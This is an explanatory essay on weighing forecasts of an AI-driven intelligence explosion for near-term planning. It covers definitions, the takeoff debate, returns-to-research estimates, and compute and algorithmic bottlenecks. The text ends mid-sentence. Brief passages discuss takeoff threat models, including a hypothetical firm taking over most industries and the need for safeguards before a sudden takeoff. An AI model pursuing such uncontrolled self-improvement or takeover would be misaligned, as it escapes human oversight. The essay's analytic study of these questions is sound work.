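# Weighing views on a possible intelligence explosion when making near-term plans

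## What an intelligence explosion is, and which questions a planner must separate

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical burst of progress in artificial intelligence caused by AI systems doing AI research. Better systems would do better research, which would produce still better systems, and advances that would otherwise take years would arrive in months or less. Researchers disagree about how likely this is, and often about what the term means.

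The disagreement matters even to people with no stake in the theory. Suppose a research institute with twelve staff has to set its budget for 2027 to 2029. The director must decide whether to sign a three-year lease, whether to hire junior analysts who need two years of training, and how much money to hold in reserve. One adviser tells her that AI systems will run AI research by 2028 and that planning for 2029 is pointless. Another expects AI companies to face diminishing returns and a chip shortage, and advises her to budget as usual. Both sound sure. She starts with a 5% probability that an intelligence explosion begins before the end of 2029, and after a few more conversations she leans towards 10%. She needs to know exactly what event the 5% refers to before she can tell whether to raise it to 10% or whether doing so should change the budget.

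### Good's argument and the step it skips

The idea goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He also forecast that such a machine would, more probably than not, exist within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

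The weak point in Good's argument is the word "unquestionably". Even if a machine can design a better successor, we don't know how much better the successor will be, or how long it will take to find the next improvement. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% more capable, and each later gain is half the size of the last (5%, then 2.5%, and so on). Every machine designs a better one, as Good described, yet capability levels off about 21% above the starting point. If every machine instead added 10%, and took as long as its predecessor to do so, capability would grow exponentially. That might be impressive, but the growth rate would stay constant. For the growth rate to rise, the percentage gains have to get larger, or come sooner, as the machines improve.

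In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers named the missing premise the proportionality thesis. Cunningham (2026) quotes it in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* as the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis may be true, but Good did not argue for it.

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats the matter as an open quantitative question and illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average, and dies out if it leads to fewer. Fermi's reactor averaged 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released with a delay. If the undelayed neutrons alone had reached 1.0006,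 the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, and a reactor is a poor guide to software, but the example separates two quantities that Good's argument leaves out: the return on each round of improvement and the time each round takes.

### Four claims that people run together

The director will often hear four different claims treated as one: that AI contributes to AI research, that AI can do all of it, that progress then keeps accelerating, and that the result changes the world outside the laboratory. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the next.

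AI already contributes to AI research. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them. That alone is a modest claim, since many technologies help to improve themselves. Better computer chips run better chip-design software, for example, without causing runaway growth in the chip industry.

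Doing all of the research is much harder. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define the threshold as AI that can, on its own and at equal cost, make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers. They add that companies might still employ people after that, because of regulation or because new methods spread slowly. Ajeya Cotra, whose milestones appear in Cunningham's survey, distinguishes three degrees of automation. AI reaches "adequacy" when it can just barely keep a field going with no humans in it, "parity" when removing the AI systems would hurt more than removing all the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would raise productivity. A company could reach adequacy while still owing most of its progress to its staff. An adviser who says "full automation by 2028" might mean any of these thresholds.

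Good did not address whether progress would then keep accelerating. Economists call acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up even when human labour and computing power stop growing. Full automation does not guarantee this, because new ideas may become harder to find faster than the automated researchers improve, or a shortage of computing time may delay their experiments. A single jump in speed is also different from self-sustaining acceleration. If AI doubled the pace of research and the pace then stayed constant, a company would do six years of work in three, which is a large change but not an explosion. Chan and colleagues regard self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for the software-driven explosion they have in mind. It is not necessarily enough, because acceleration can start and then fade, and Cunningham and colleagues stress that the forces behind it may weaken.

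Rapid progress in AI research might not bring rapid change elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, such as skill at making AI training more efficient, from the "broad" ones that most of the economy would pay for. The narrow capabilities could improve rapidly without the broad ones. Chan and colleagues concede that even broadly superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, since experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval all take time. In their example, AI might design a vaccine very quickly, but somebody would still have to manufacture it, distribute it and give it to people individually.

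This last claim probably matters most to the institute, because its lease and hiring depend on funders, clients and the job market, and only indirectly on the pace of progress inside an AI company. The outside world can also change without an intelligence explosion. For example, a system that does a junior analyst's work cheaply would disrupt the hiring plan even if AI progress then stopped.

### How two experts can agree and still give different numbers

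Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues, writing in the same month, reserve the term for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. In a mathematical model, this is a curve that climbs towards a vertical line at a particular date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this. Modellers use such curves because they may fit for a while, and assume that some limit will take effect before that date. Ord also describes growth that outpaces every exponential but remains finite at every date. Such growth could meet Chan and colleagues' definition but not Cunningham and colleagues'.

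The choice of definition can greatly change the probability an expert states. Suppose two experts agree on a 75% chance of no lasting speed-up over the next decade, a 15% chance of a period in which several years of progress fit into a single year, and a 10% chance of a period in which years of progress fit into a few months. In every case they expect capability to stay finite. Asked for the chance of an explosion as Chan and colleagues define it, both answer 10%. Asked about infinite capability in finite time, both answer zero. Cunningham's survey also lists a looser definition, from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which requires only that software advances squeeze multiple years of AI progress into one year. By that definition, both would answer 25% if software drives both kinds of speed-up. A planner who averaged these figures would be mixing answers to three different questions.

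Economists often measure the growth of output instead. William Nordhaus puts his "singularity" at economic growth above 20% a year, and Tom Davidson, in a 2021 report, called growth in world output "explosive" above 30%. World output would double in a little under four years at 20% growth and in about two years and eight months at 30%. Growth could reach either rate years after a burst of progress inside AI laboratories, or never reach it.

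"Recursive self-improvement", the other common label, is also ambiguous. Researchers at METR, an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, note that some people use it for any feedback in which AI helps create better AI, some only for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, and some only for AI that improves itself with full autonomy. The director may therefore learn nothing new from a headline saying that recursive self-improvement has begun.

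She settles on Chan and colleagues' definition, an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less, and adds that it must begin before the end of 2029. Chan and colleagues leave a precise test for the onset to future work, but the definition still excludes most of the other things her advisers might have meant.

### The debate over takeoff, from 2008 to 2023

Good's argument attracted more speculation than analysis for about forty years. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the dispute that shaped today's vocabulary, which took place on a blog in late 2008. "Foom" is the participants' word for a very rapid rise. Robin Hanson, an economist, asked readers to imagine a company that improves its own tools, uses the better tools to improve them further, and keeps the results to itself until it can take over most industries.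 He asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson compared it with a real case. In the 1960s Douglas Engelbart's team built the computer mouse and a working hypertext system as part of a plan to make tools that help people make better tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson argued that effective tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users, so a small group cannot get far ahead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, replied that much depends on how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought human brains had an advantage over other animals in this respect, but that Engelbart's team had none over its rivals.

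In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued for the gradualist side and proposed a test for it. In a "slow takeoff", world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. It now takes roughly 25 years to double. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's account of his later argument with Yudkowsky, gives Christiano's central reason, which is that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it and will already have visible effects. He still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

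Writers differ on what counts as a "slow" takeoff. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 scheme, which AI Impacts presents alongside Christiano's test, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Much of what Christiano calls slow would be moderate in Bostrom's scheme. As Astral Codex Ten explains, a gradual takeoff gives warning and leaves time to test weaker systems and bring governments on board, whereas every safeguard has to be ready before a sudden one begins.

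*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) models how long AI would take to go from being able to readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to being able to automate all of them. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, this would take about three years, with significantly superhuman systems following within another year. The blog took this as proof that "slow takeoff" had been a misnomer, since progress can be gradual and continuous but still very fast. The institute's budget also covers three years, so even a takeoff with no sudden jump could be mostly over before the director next makes a plan.

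### Concepts for reading the evidence

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1% change in one input, with the other inputs fixed. If the elasticity of research progress with respect to the number of researchers is 0.5, then 1% more researchers yield about 0.5% more progress, and a laboratory has to quadruple its staff to double its pace. Arguments about bottlenecks are mostly about whether some elasticity is high or low, and whether it will stay that way.

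Open Philanthropy, which published Davidson's report, describes effective compute as a combination of the amount of computing power and the quality of the algorithms that use it. If a company doubles the computing power it uses to train a model and also finds methods that need only a third as much computing power for a given capability, its algorithmic efficiency triples and its effective compute grows sixfold. The contribution from algorithms is substantial. By one simple measure in Cunningham and colleagues, the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

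Capability itself is harder to measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks into one score per model. If one model scores 140 and its successor 150, the successor did better overall, but you can't tell from the scores which jobs it can now do unaided. METR's time horizon is closer to everyday terms. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model may finish them in minutes. Cunningham and colleagues use both measures as common yardsticks but warn that both have flaws.

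A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. The director can use one to break down her 5%. Suppose she thinks there is a 25% chance that AI can do all of AI research in time for an explosion to begin by the end of 2029, and a 20% chance that, if so, one does begin by then. Multiplying these gives 5%, if she ignores the chance of an explosion without full automation. She could move to 10% by doubling either the chance of automation to 50% or the conditional chance to 40%, leaving the other unchanged. Doubling the chance of automation raises the probability of fully automated AI research without an explosion from 20% to 40%, while doubling the conditional chance lowers it to 15%. An institute that sells analysis should plan differently depending on which estimate changed.

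### The chain of questions

The director's problem therefore breaks into questions that she can take in order:

1. When AI improves, does the next improvement come enough sooner, or turn out enough larger, for progress to feed on itself?
2. What could slow or stop that loop, and how soon?
3. Do the records of computing power and capability show an acceleration already?
4. How much more AI research do people get done today because they have AI to help them?
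5. What do experts expect, and are they forecasting the same event?
6. How far should their answers move her from 5%?
7. What does the new figure imply for 2027, 2028 and 2029, including the likelier futures in which no explosion happens?
8. Which decisions come out differently at 10% than at 5%, and what would she have to observe, fixed in advance, to change them later?

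## How AI research could speed itself up

When an AI company finds a better training method today, it gets a better model but still has the same number of people looking for the next method. Once AI systems do the research, a better model also adds to the research effort. Progress then accelerates if research effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 AI researchers on its computers, and they find a way to run an equally good researcher on half the computing power. The company can now run 20,000 without buying more chips. If the next halving takes twice as much work, the 20,000 finish it in the same time the 10,000 took for the first, and the pace stays the same. If it takes only 50% more work, they finish in three-quarters of the time. If it takes three times as much work, they take 50% longer, and progress slows even though the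 workforce has doubled.

### From better software to more researchers

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examine this loop for a fixed stock of hardware in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Their scenario starts with AI systems that can replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. These systems improve the software, meaning training methods, model designs, data and the tools around a model. A company can use better software in its own research almost immediately, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. An explosion driven by software alone could therefore be especially fast.

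Better software can add research effort in two ways. If models need less computing power to run, the company can run more copies. If they need less to train, it can train a more capable model with the same computing power. Extra capability is harder to measure than extra copies. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, point out that we have almost no data on whether a researcher who is twice as smart is worth two researchers. They add that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world.

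The automated workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). In one test of AI research skills, models produced about half a million tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues say this estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and they assume that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than current ones. Even their low figure of two million is far more than the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ.

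### The equation and its threshold

Most models of the loop use an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technological progress in the whole economy:

Ȧ = L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is the speed at which it rises, and L is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ = 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ = 0.5, because researchers duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as efficiency rises.

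Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

g = Ȧ/A = L^λ / A^β

If g is steady, the top and bottom of this fraction must grow equally fast, so λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A. The ratio r = λ/β is therefore the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Economists call r the returns to research and can estimate it from historical trends without knowing λ or β separately.

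Full automation changes what drives L. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, and research effort grows in proportion to efficiency, then L = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the growth rate gives:

g = k^λ · A^(λ−β)

If r is below 1, the exponent λ−β is negative, so efficiency keeps improving but its growth rate falls. If r is 1, the exponent is zero and growth stays exponential. If r is above 1, every gain in efficiency raises the growth rate, so the acceleration sustains itself.

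This threshold depends heavily on the assumption that effort grows in proportion to efficiency. The assumption is exact when efficiency gains reduce the compute needed to run each copy, but Chan and colleagues call it potentially questionable when the gains produce more capable models. If doubling training efficiency made the AI workforce only 41% more effective, L would grow as the square root of A, the exponent would be λ/2−β, and progress would accelerate only if r exceeded 2. More capable models could also increase effort more than proportionally, since many mediocre researchers may never do what one brilliant researcher can.

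Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold by dividing the strength of the feedback by the rate at which further progress becomes harder. In his basic model, the overall speed of research does not affect this ratio. A company below the threshold can therefore progress quickly by hiring people and buying chips, while a company just above it may look unremarkable for some time. For the institute's director, a year of rapid AI progress is thus weak evidence that the loop has become self-sustaining.

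### Why diminishing returns do not settle the question

Sceptics often point out that research has long been getting less productive. The standard reference is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Chan and colleagues summarise it as showing that fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed substantially more research labour to sustain the same rate of progress. The philosopher David Thorstad uses such findings to argue against an intelligence explosion. He reasons that if each improvement takes more work than the last, self-improving AI should face the same problem.

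These findings show that β is above zero, but an explosion only requires β to be smaller than λ. For example, if a field's research staff doubles every ten years while its product's performance doubles every two, each doubling of performance takes more people than the one before, which is the pattern Bloom and colleagues found. Yet performance grows five times as fast as effort, so r is 5. If the product itself could do the research, progress would accelerate.

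Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by spending, which covers equipment as well as people. In the sceptics' favour, Chan and colleagues note that r is lower if only labour increases, as it would in a software-driven explosion. Thorstad's argument therefore needs evidence that r is below 1 for AI software, which the general record of diminishing returns cannot provide.

### What the estimates of r are worth

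Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They compared growth in efficiency with growth in research effort, which they approximated by the number of published papers in each field. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, starts just above the threshold. The other two intervals, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, span it.

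A paper count is a crude measure of effort, so Ho and Whitfill also tried figures from OpenAI for 2022 to 2025. Spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight, partly because OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries. With these weights, and assuming that doubling both inputs doubles research effort, effort roughly tripled each year. By the estimate they used, efficiency also tripled each year. This gives an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

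Small changes in the measurement of efficiency can therefore reverse the conclusion. With effort tripling each year, efficiency growth of 3x a year gives r = 1, since both grow at the same rate. Efficiency growth of 10x gives r = ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1. Published estimates cover almost exactly this range:

| Estimate of efficiency growth | Doubling time | Growth per year | r if effort triples each year |
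|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, training language models, 2012–2023 | 8 months | 2.8x | 0.95 |
| Forethought, compromise between training and running costs | 6 months | 4x | 1.3 |
| Figure that Chan and colleagues use for training | 4.5 months | 6.3x | 1.7 |
| Informal analysis of the cost of running equally good models, since November 2021 | 3.6 months | 10x | 2.1 |

The last row is probably too high, since it includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. The first row is probably too low, because it leaves out improvements made after a model's main training, such as fine-tuning and better tools. The first row is also uncertain, since Epoch AI's 95% interval for its doubling time runs from 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to an r from 1.5 down to 0.5.

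Other errors are harder to quantify. Counting papers on language models misses ideas from neighbouring fields, such as the "residual connections" that modern language models took from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think academic effort has probably grown more slowly than effort inside companies, so including it would raise r. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that the simple model instead overestimates r if software progress elsewhere contributes to the gains.

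The more serious problem for a software-only loop is that computing power was growing rapidly throughout the period. Some methods, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, bring much larger gains when training uses a lot of computing power than when it uses little. A historical estimate may therefore count as software progress some gains that depended on bigger computers. If so, r would be lower once hardware stopped growing. A shortage of computing power for experiments could lower r further. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested whether AI labour can make up for such a shortage, and two versions of their model gave opposite answers.

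It is also unclear whether r should describe one laboratory or several. In Burtsev's model, several laboratories can be self-amplifying together when none of them is on its own. Suppose each unit of progress at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 units of further progress there and 0.4 units at the rival, which reads the papers and hires away staff. Each laboratory alone would fall short of the threshold of 1, but together they reach 1.1. Data from one company might not show this at all.

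The recent trend in AI efficiency may also be a poor guide to future approaches. Forethought cites a survey of algorithms of all kinds, which found that close to half of the algorithm families had gained almost no efficiency on very large datasets over several decades. About a quarter had doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter had doubled more than once a year. Language models belong in the fastest group, but a different approach to AI might improve more slowly.

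Chan and colleagues conclude that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, though they stress that their data are limited and their assumptions simplified. This seems a fair reading of the central estimates, but an r of 1 is well within the range of error, and the most important adjustment for a fixed stock of hardware lowers the estimate. Ho and Whitfill doubt that more statistical analysis of the same records would help much. They recommend experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing their progress.

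### How fast the pace would rise

Even a firm estimate of r above 1 would not tell the director whether to expect a tenfold acceleration in two years or in ten. The speed depends on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio. Write e for that difference (it has nothing to do with the mathematical constant e). Since β = λ/r:

e = λ − β = λ(1 − 1/r)

The growth rate of efficiency (A) is proportional to A^e, so it rises by e% for every 1% rise in A. If the growth rate starts at g, it will be g/(1 − e·g·t) after t years. It reaches ten times its starting value after 0.9/(e·g) years.

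Suppose efficiency is tripling each year when full automation begins, so that g = ln 3, or about 1.1. The table shows the wait for a tenfold pace and how far efficiency must rise on the way:

| r | λ | Years to a tenfold pace | Rise in efficiency needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 1 | 1.7 | 130-fold |
| 1.9 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 17,000-fold |
| 1.2 | 1 | 4.9 | 1 million-fold |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 9.8 | 1 trillion-fold |

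These figures assume that AI does all of the research from the first day, that no bottleneck slows it, and that the pace does not jump when research is automated. If full automation arrived in January 2028 and λ were 1, the pace would be ten times faster by autumn 2029 at r = 1.9, but not until late 2032 at r = 1.2. To defend her estimate of a 20% chance of an explosion if full automation arrives in time, the director needs a view on λ and the starting pace as well as on r.

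Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would reach ten times its starting pace in "about 1.5 years". They average λ and β over Ho and Whitfill's three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of efficiency then raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Reaching the tenfold pace requires about 8.5 doublings. They round this up to nine, which take 17 months in total. The continuous formula gives 15 months from the same inputs.

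λ is the least reliable input. A value of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they never duplicated any work and also made each other more productive. Ho and Whitfill themselves call an exponent above 1 unrealistic. Their data give only one average trend for each field, which is enough to estimate r but not to separate λ from β. Ord presents the same equation with λ no higher than 1.

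Changing λ to 1 while keeping r at 1.39 lengthens the wait from 15 to 21 months. If efficiency also starts by tripling each year, rather than doubling every 4.5 months, the wait is almost three years, or almost six with λ = 0.5. The director should therefore treat 1.5 years as the fast end of a wide range, at least for a loop that starts without a jump.

Eth and Davidson expect a sudden jump in the pace of progress, because companies could soon run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. With λ = 1, the Jones equation implausibly implies that a workforce a thousand times larger would immediately make progress a thousand times faster. Ho and Whitfill reject such results, since researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. A modest jump is easier to believe, and it would still matter. If automation doubled the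 pace at once, a further tenfold increase in the pace would take only half as long.

Even with r below 1, a large enough jump in pace could produce a burst of progress. If r = 0.8, λ = 1 and the pace jumps tenfold on the day of automation, the pace would fall by half within about four and a half months, but in that time the company would make progress that would have taken two and a half years at the old rate. This would fit the wording of the director's definition but lack the self-sustaining acceleration that Chan and colleagues require. She has to decide whether a burst counts, since it could disrupt her plans just as much.

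### Where the acceleration would end

Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because computation has physical limits, but consider it uncertain how much progress is possible before then. That amount matters most when r is only slightly above 1. If researchers could improve the algorithms a thousandfold in total, and λ = 1, the pace of progress would peak at about three times its starting value with r = 1.2, but could reach 26 times with r = 1.9.

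Ord lists several ceilings that an intelligence explosion might hit long before the limits of intelligence. Even the best possible neural network may fall far short of what some other method could do with the same hardware, and the training data may lack information that a model needs to learn certain skills. Similarly, in Burtsev's model, progress can amplify itself for a while, then drop back below the threshold for self-amplification as the current approach nears exhaustion. A scientific advance could make the self-amplification last longer.

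The time each round of improvement takes is another kind of limit. In the continuous formula, the pace becomes infinite soon after it has risen tenfold. Ord traces this to the assumption that improvements feed back into research instantly. In reality, a company has to design, train and test a model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. He shows that capability can go to infinity by a particular date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. A fixed generation time rules this out, however large the gain per round.

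Ord illustrates the point with a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, computer speed doubles in two years, and AI researchers running on those computers then work twice as fast. They achieve the next doubling in one year, the next in six months, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years. Each round only doubles the speed, so this result depends entirely on the rounds getting shorter, and real rounds cannot shrink forever. Ord notes that some rounds take only seconds, such as rewriting the software tools around a model, but these change a tiny part of the system and would soon run out of improvements. Better pretraining (a model's main training stage) takes months, and a new chip-making technology can take decades.

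Ord expects an intelligence explosion to pass through several phases if each generation of AI takes some minimum time to develop and improves on the last by the same percentage. Growth is exponential at first, at the speed of human research. The growth rate then rises as AI does more of the work and each generation takes less time. Once development time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, then levels off as capability nears its limit.

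That second rate depends on the floor on how long each round takes. If each round doubled efficiency, three-month rounds would raise efficiency 16-fold a year, about two and a half times the pace of a yearly tripling. One-month rounds would raise it about 4,000-fold a year, or seven and a half times that pace. To sustain ten times the pace of a yearly tripling with three-month rounds, the automated researchers would have to make their algorithms almost 16 times as efficient in each round.

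## What could slow or stop the loop

The accelerations calculated so far assume that automated researchers are held back only by new ideas getting harder to find. They also need computing power for experiments, data to train models on and time for the training to finish, and some of the work may still need people. A shortage of any of these could slow progress even if r is well above 1. Some shortages would rule out a software-driven explosion, while others would only delay it past 2029 or confine it to a few subjects such as programming and mathematics.

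### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. If a company's research workforce grows a hundredfold while its stock of chips stays the same, each researcher has a hundredth as much computing power. The researchers might cope by planning experiments more carefully or running smaller ones, but they might also spend most of their time waiting for chips to become available.

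Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. Whitfill and Wu tried to find out which description fits AI research. They use a standard production function in which research effort F depends on computing power K and labour L:

F = [γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ (gamma) reflects how much computing power matters relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ).

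The table shows the result of adding labour alone, if γ is 0.5 and both inputs start at 1:

| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Ceiling on effort, however much labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35x | none |
| 1 | 10x | none |
| 0.89 | 7x | about 300x |
| 0.5 | 2x | 2x |
| 0 | 1x | 1x |

A σ slightly below 1 still allows a large one-off speed-up but makes self-sustaining acceleration harder to achieve. Whitfill and Wu derive the conditions for a loop on fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, the threshold from the previous section still applies, and r only has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1/(1−γ). With the two-thirds weight on computing power that Ho and Whitfill used for OpenAI, r would have to exceed 3, which is higher than any of their central estimates. If σ is below 1, acceleration can sustain itself only if ideas become easier to find as the field advances. Human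 researchers could then set off an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When wages rise relative to the price of computing power, a company should buy more computing power per employee, and σ measures how strongly it responds. Staff numbers came from a business database that does not separate researchers from other employees. Wages came partly from company accounts and partly from job advertisements and salary websites. The figures for research computing were the weakest. According to a news report, OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024 was a third of its spending on training, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year.

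The first specification uses the raw amount of computing power and gives a σ of 2.58, so labour and computing power are good substitutes. The second assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models, so it replaces computing power with the number of such experiments a company can run. This gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

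The two specifications give different values of σ because the computing power needed for a near-frontier experiment grew faster than the price of computing power fell relative to wages. Suppose a researcher's wage rises fourfold relative to the price of computing power, and the company responds by buying 16 times as much computing power per researcher. Measured in computing power, σ is 2, because the company has moved strongly towards the cheaper input. But if frontier models also take 64 times as much computing power to train, a near-frontier experiment now costs 16 times as much relative to wages, and the company can run only a quarter as many per researcher. Measured in experiments, the same purchases give a σ of 0.5, because the company has cut back much less than the price rose.

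Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two specifications. The first has better data behind it, but if it were correct, adding the size of frontier models should not have changed the result. The second depends on the assumed ratio of one to three, which fixes the number of frontier experiments at the same level every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. The exact ratio would not matter if it had stayed constant, but there is little evidence that it did. The first result is also less robust than Whitfill and Wu suggest. They describe all their checks as "qualitatively similar", but a different way of calculating the price of computing power lowers the first estimate from above 1 to 0.89.

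The main reply to the compute objection is that researchers can learn from small experiments. Companies already use results from small models to predict how large ones will perform, and Chan and colleagues think further research could plausibly improve these predictions. In the second specification, however, a fixed skill at extrapolation does not remove the limit, so automated researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. More efficient algorithms don't remove the limit either, because they increase the effective computing power for experiments and for frontier models by the same proportion. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easy way to get better evidence, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

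### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

A software-driven explosion also requires better algorithms to take the place of bigger training runs. By one widely used estimate, algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, but most of that gain may appear only in very large models (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025).

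They began with a small modern language model, replaced its components with older versions, and measured how much more computing power it then needed to perform equally well. Most of the newer components saved less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested saved a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the type of network language researchers commonly used before the transformer. Multiplying the individual savings gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for three innovations they did not test brings the total to about 76, far short of 22,000.

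They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with computing power. Extrapolating to 2023 computing budgets, they estimate that switching to transformers cut the computing power needed by a factor of 352, and that a better balance between model size and training data cut it by another factor of 3.7. These two changes make up 88% of the total gain they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale.

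If future algorithms follow this pattern, automated researchers on fixed hardware would soon run out of useful improvements. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, but efficiency counts only up to the amount of compute. With 100 units of compute, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising efficiency further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips.

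The finding also makes estimates of r harder to trust. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever-larger transformers with one modern addition seems to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage when compared with ordinary transformers. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate, based on this work, that progress at small scale is 1.5-fold a year. If research effort tripled each year, that would put r at about 0.4, well below the threshold.

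The 0.4 estimate has several limitations. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), so the figures for 2023 budgets are a long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better tuning might have improved the LSTMs. Their analysis also stops at innovations from 2023 and leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. By one estimate, the move to such models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute.

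Cunningham and colleagues accept that algorithmic progress has favoured large models, but attribute this to companies buying more chips every year, which gave their researchers little reason to look for methods that work best with a fixed amount of computing power. If companies could no longer get more chips, their researchers could start looking for such methods, as some university laboratories already have. This is plausible, but nobody knows how much progress that would bring. Some of the best methods also look unremarkable in small tests, so researchers short of computing power might pass over the next transformer because it did not seem worth a large experiment.

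### Tasks that AI cannot do

Even a small amount of remaining human work can limit the overall speed. Suppose 10% of the work in a research project stays at human speed and AI does the other 90% s times as fast. If the tasks have to happen one after another, the whole project speeds up by a factor of:

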